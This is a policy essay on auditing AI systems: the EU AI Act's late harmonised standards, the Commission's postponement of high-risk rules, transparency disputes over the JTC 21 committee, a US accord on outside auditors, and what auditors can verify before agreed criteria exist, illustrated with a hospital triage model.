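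Manheim and colleagues mainly argue that AI changes in ways a fixed standard can't anticipate. Within about a year of its launch, ChatGPT had moved to a new underlying model and could work with images. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used a language model to carry out multi-step plans. The model had not changed, but people could now use it in a way that earlier audits had not tested. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, since some faults in training data can't be seen in the finished product.

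AI companies would have reason to influence a board with this much power, since they could steer it towards methods that their own products pass. They would also employ many of the people qualified to sit on it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that the pharmaceutical industry has captured regulators in this way, but think a new board could learn from such failures. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body whose standards would need final government approval. This safeguard would make it harder for companies to write the rules alone, but it would also expose the board to the political pressure that NIST's AI centre has faced.

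Constant revision also makes results harder to compare. Suppose one triage model misses 4% of emergencies on the board's test in January, and another misses 6% on a harder version in June. The hospital can't tell which model is better. The board could solve this by running a group of existing models on both versions. If they missed an average of 4% on the old test and 7% on the new one, the June model would be better than average and the January model would be average. This works only if the definition of a missed emergency stays the same, so the board should revise it much less often than the test cases.

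## What happens when law relies on standards that are not finished?

In 2024 the EU passed its AI Act, which leaves much of the technical detail to standards that nobody had yet written. The standards came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, by 16 months for some and a year for others.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that act as safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act's list also includes emergency triage, so a company that sells the triage model in the EU will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no limit on missed emergencies.

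### How a standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard normally goes through five steps:

1. *Request.* The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies to cover particular legal requirements. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023.
2. *Drafting.* Experts write the text in a joint committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in June 2021. They join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the drafts.
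3. *Public enquiry.* The national bodies vote on the draft, and they and other interested parties send comments.
4. *Formal vote.* The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies vote on the final text.
5. *Citation.* The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so if authorities think a company following the standard has broken the law, they have to show it. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to find its own way to show that it complies. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a manufacturer could have it for record-keeping but not for accuracy.

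### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that date, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission amended its request in June 2025 and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too.

The first deadline of 23 months was optimistic, since a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The subject was also hard, and the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) describes particular difficulty in reaching consensus on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. In those areas, standard-setters may have to choose between competing measures, a choice they can avoid when a standard only requires companies to keep records.

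In the autumn of 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. On 30 September they stopped registering proposals for AI standards that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause would last until JTC 21 had dealt with the comments from the public enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, reports. Two weeks later the boards adopted two more measures:

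- If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.
- A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the acceleration measures exceptional and temporary and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards.

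According to CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, while supporters thought the plan balanced urgency with transparency.

The critics are right to worry about errors found late. If a draft skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. Suppose a national body approves a draft on bias but shows that its measure can't detect a model that underrates patients from one ethnic group. Normally the committee could correct the measure before the final vote, but without that vote the faulty measure would go into the published standard. If the Commission cited the standard, manufacturers could rely on the measure until a new version appeared.

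The Commission can refuse to cite a faulty standard. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference. These checks reduce the risk of relying on standards, but only if somebody notices the fault and thinks it serious enough to act on.

### What the first standard covers

The first standard under the Act, EN 18286, seems to have taken the normal route. The vote on its formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard now has legal force. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management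 system.

A quality management system is the set of procedures an organisation uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governing, documenting and controlling an AI system throughout its life. The standard applies to every sector. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped to draft the standard, welcomes it for turning legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify.

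The standard therefore concerns the organisation's processes, not its choice of technique. A company that makes a triage model would need a procedure for testing it and records showing that staff followed the procedure. The company could still decide for itself what counts as a correct rating, as the four teams that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed did.

According to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

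The standards that might say more about the model itself are unfinished. A list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), shows their state in July 2026:

| Subject | Draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Trustworthiness: logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 |
| Accuracy of computer vision systems | prEN 18281 |
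| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |

According to European Parliament Research, the rest of the requested standards were still in development on 21 October, leaving little time to meet the end-of-year target.

The drafts on computer vision and bias are the most likely to narrow the choice of technique, since their titles mention evaluation methods and measures. But a standard on computer vision would be of little use for a triage model that processes symptoms and medical histories. The Ada Lovelace Institute earlier described JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and proposed a European benchmarking institute to address the questions they left open.

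Starting with processes makes sense because experts agree on them most. But it also means that a manufacturer can be presumed to comply with the law on how it manages its work before any European standard defines what counts as a missed emergency. A hospital that sees "conforms to EN 18286" in a brochure could easily mistake this for a claim about the model's performance.

### Was the EU right to postpone the rules?

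The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

The law attributes the delay to missing standards, the late arrival of other guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. JTC 21 therefore shouldn't be blamed for the whole postponement. The Act could also have applied without standards, since companies don't have to use them.

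Supporters of the delay reply that compliance would have been expensive and uncertain. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a guide for businesses, says that without standards and guidance, the original date of August 2026 was unrealistic for many companies. The amending law also warns that authorities in different countries might interpret the requirements differently. The manufacturer of a triage system could have paid for a test that satisfied the French authority, then found that the German authority required a different one.

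The delay leaves people without the protection the rules would have given them. Mondaq's guide gives the example of a sandwich chain that must follow food laws and admit inspectors, while its software for screening job applicants faces no equivalent regime. The AI Act's high-risk requirements won't close that gap until December 2027. Companies that prepared for 2026 also lose some of their advantage over competitors that waited.

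For some products, the delay could last much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date in the Act, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. This exemption ends when the design changes significantly. A manufacturer with an older triage model might therefore put off an improvement that would bring the model under the rules.

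According to a summary published by the Austrian Parliament, the Commission's original proposal would have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on when standards or other support became available. The final law uses fixed dates instead. This is the better choice, because a conditional date would let disagreement in a technical committee postpone the rules indefinitely and would give companies on the committee a reason to work slowly if they disliked the law. But fixed dates only help if the EU keeps to them, and it has already moved them once.

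The EU could also use "common specifications", which are technical requirements the Commission can write when a harmonised standard is unavailable. The Commission's proposed reform of standard-setting would clarify when to use them, and aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. For triage, a modest specification could define an urgent case and require manufacturers to report both under-triage and over-triage. The Commission could then ask for comparable results without first deciding which test is best.

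### Who should write rules with legal force?

Much of the dispute about JTC 21 is about who sits on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies dominated the work and were pushing for weak standards. It named Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and Oracle. It also said that independent experts and civil society groups had fewer people and less money.

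The report drew on social media, public documents and interviews with just over ten people, so its evidence about the committee's balance is limited. Outsiders can't easily get better evidence. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, officials replied in August 2025 that they held no documents on the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

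The group had complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions treat the public. It relied on James Elliott Construction, a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and argued that the public should therefore be able to see how they are written. Euronews (2025) quotes its campaigner Bram Vranken, who objected that the EU was using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights and fairness. Unlike a safety standard for plugs, a standard on bias involves a judgement about which differences between people are acceptable.

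The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it described standardisation as a private activity and said it had no power to interfere in technical content as long as a standard followed the proper procedure and matched the law.

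That limit makes the Commission's review a weaker answer to the complaint. Suppose a draft offers two measures of bias that both fit the Act's wording, and companies on the committee favour the one their products pass. The Commission could reasonably find the draft matches the law. People outside the committee would need its minutes and the experts' affiliations to see how it chose.

CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small businesses, academics and non-profit groups. ANEC's part in EN 18286 shows that consumer representatives can contribute. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these systems, so excluding them would probably produce worse standards. Still, under the October 2025 decision, the members of the small drafting group came from experts who were already active, which presumably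 favours people whose employers can pay for years of meetings.

In May 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and information about who sits on JTC 21. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to seek greater transparency from the organisations that write the standards.

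The Commission may have followed the existing rules even if those rules require too little disclosure. Publishing affiliations and minutes would let outsiders test the claim that companies dominate, without requiring JTC 21 to change any technical decision. Neither side can settle that claim with the information now public.

### Hiring auditors before writing the criteria

The United States is trying to get outside auditors in place before it has minimum standards for what they should examine. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls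 are due by 31 January 2027.

Internal controls are a company's own safeguards against mistakes and misconduct, such as requiring two people to approve a model's release. The accord covers the companies' controls, whereas the EU's high-risk rules cover AI systems used for particular purposes, including products from much smaller firms.

A closer European comparison is the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models and was directing developers to the code instead. The code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, but developers still have legal duties for these models.

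The American order has a discouraging precedent in the steamboat inspections of 1838, which began without criteria and had no detectable effect on explosions. Steamboat inspectors waited 14 years for criteria, but the planned wait this time is one month, and the auditors can use December to learn how each company works.

Europe's missed deadlines are a reason to doubt that useful standards will arrive so quickly. But the American standards concern internal controls, which should be easier to agree on than how to test a model. The four months after the accord may be enough time to require a record of who can turn off a safeguard, though they are unlikely to be enough to establish which test best shows whether the safeguard works.

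### What can an auditor check without a standard?

An auditor can check facts and a company's compliance with its own rules. Judging whether those rules are good enough is harder. For a triage model, the division would look roughly like this:

| Question | What the auditor can do now | What still needs an agreed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Did the manufacturer test the version it sells? | Compare the test records with the installed software | Which changes require a new test |
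| Is the reported result correct? | Rerun the test and have physicians relabel some cases | How closely the results must match |
| Do staff follow the company's procedures? | Check a random sample of records | Whether the procedures are adequate |
| Did the manufacturer overlook a hazard? | Ask nurses and outside experts what could go wrong | Which hazards every manufacturer must consider |
| Is the model safe enough? | Compare it with the hospital's existing service | How many missed emergencies are acceptable |

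Some of these checks can give precise answers. Suppose a manufacturer requires staff to review every incident report within a week, and an auditor picks 60 reports at random from several thousand. If 5% of all reviews were late, the auditor would find no late reviews in the sample only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% were late. But the manufacturer chose the one-week limit, and the sample provides no evidence that a week is soon enough.

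The same applies to an AI company's controls. If its policy allows only ten named people to turn off a model's monitoring, an auditor can list the accounts that can do this and try to turn the monitoring off from an ordinary account. An eleventh such account would be a clear failure under any standard. But until somebody sets a criterion, the auditor has to judge whether ten is too many.

Auditors can make these judgements more useful by recording their criteria in advance and keeping the raw results. For example, if a later standard defines urgent cases differently, someone can then recalculate a triage model's error rate.
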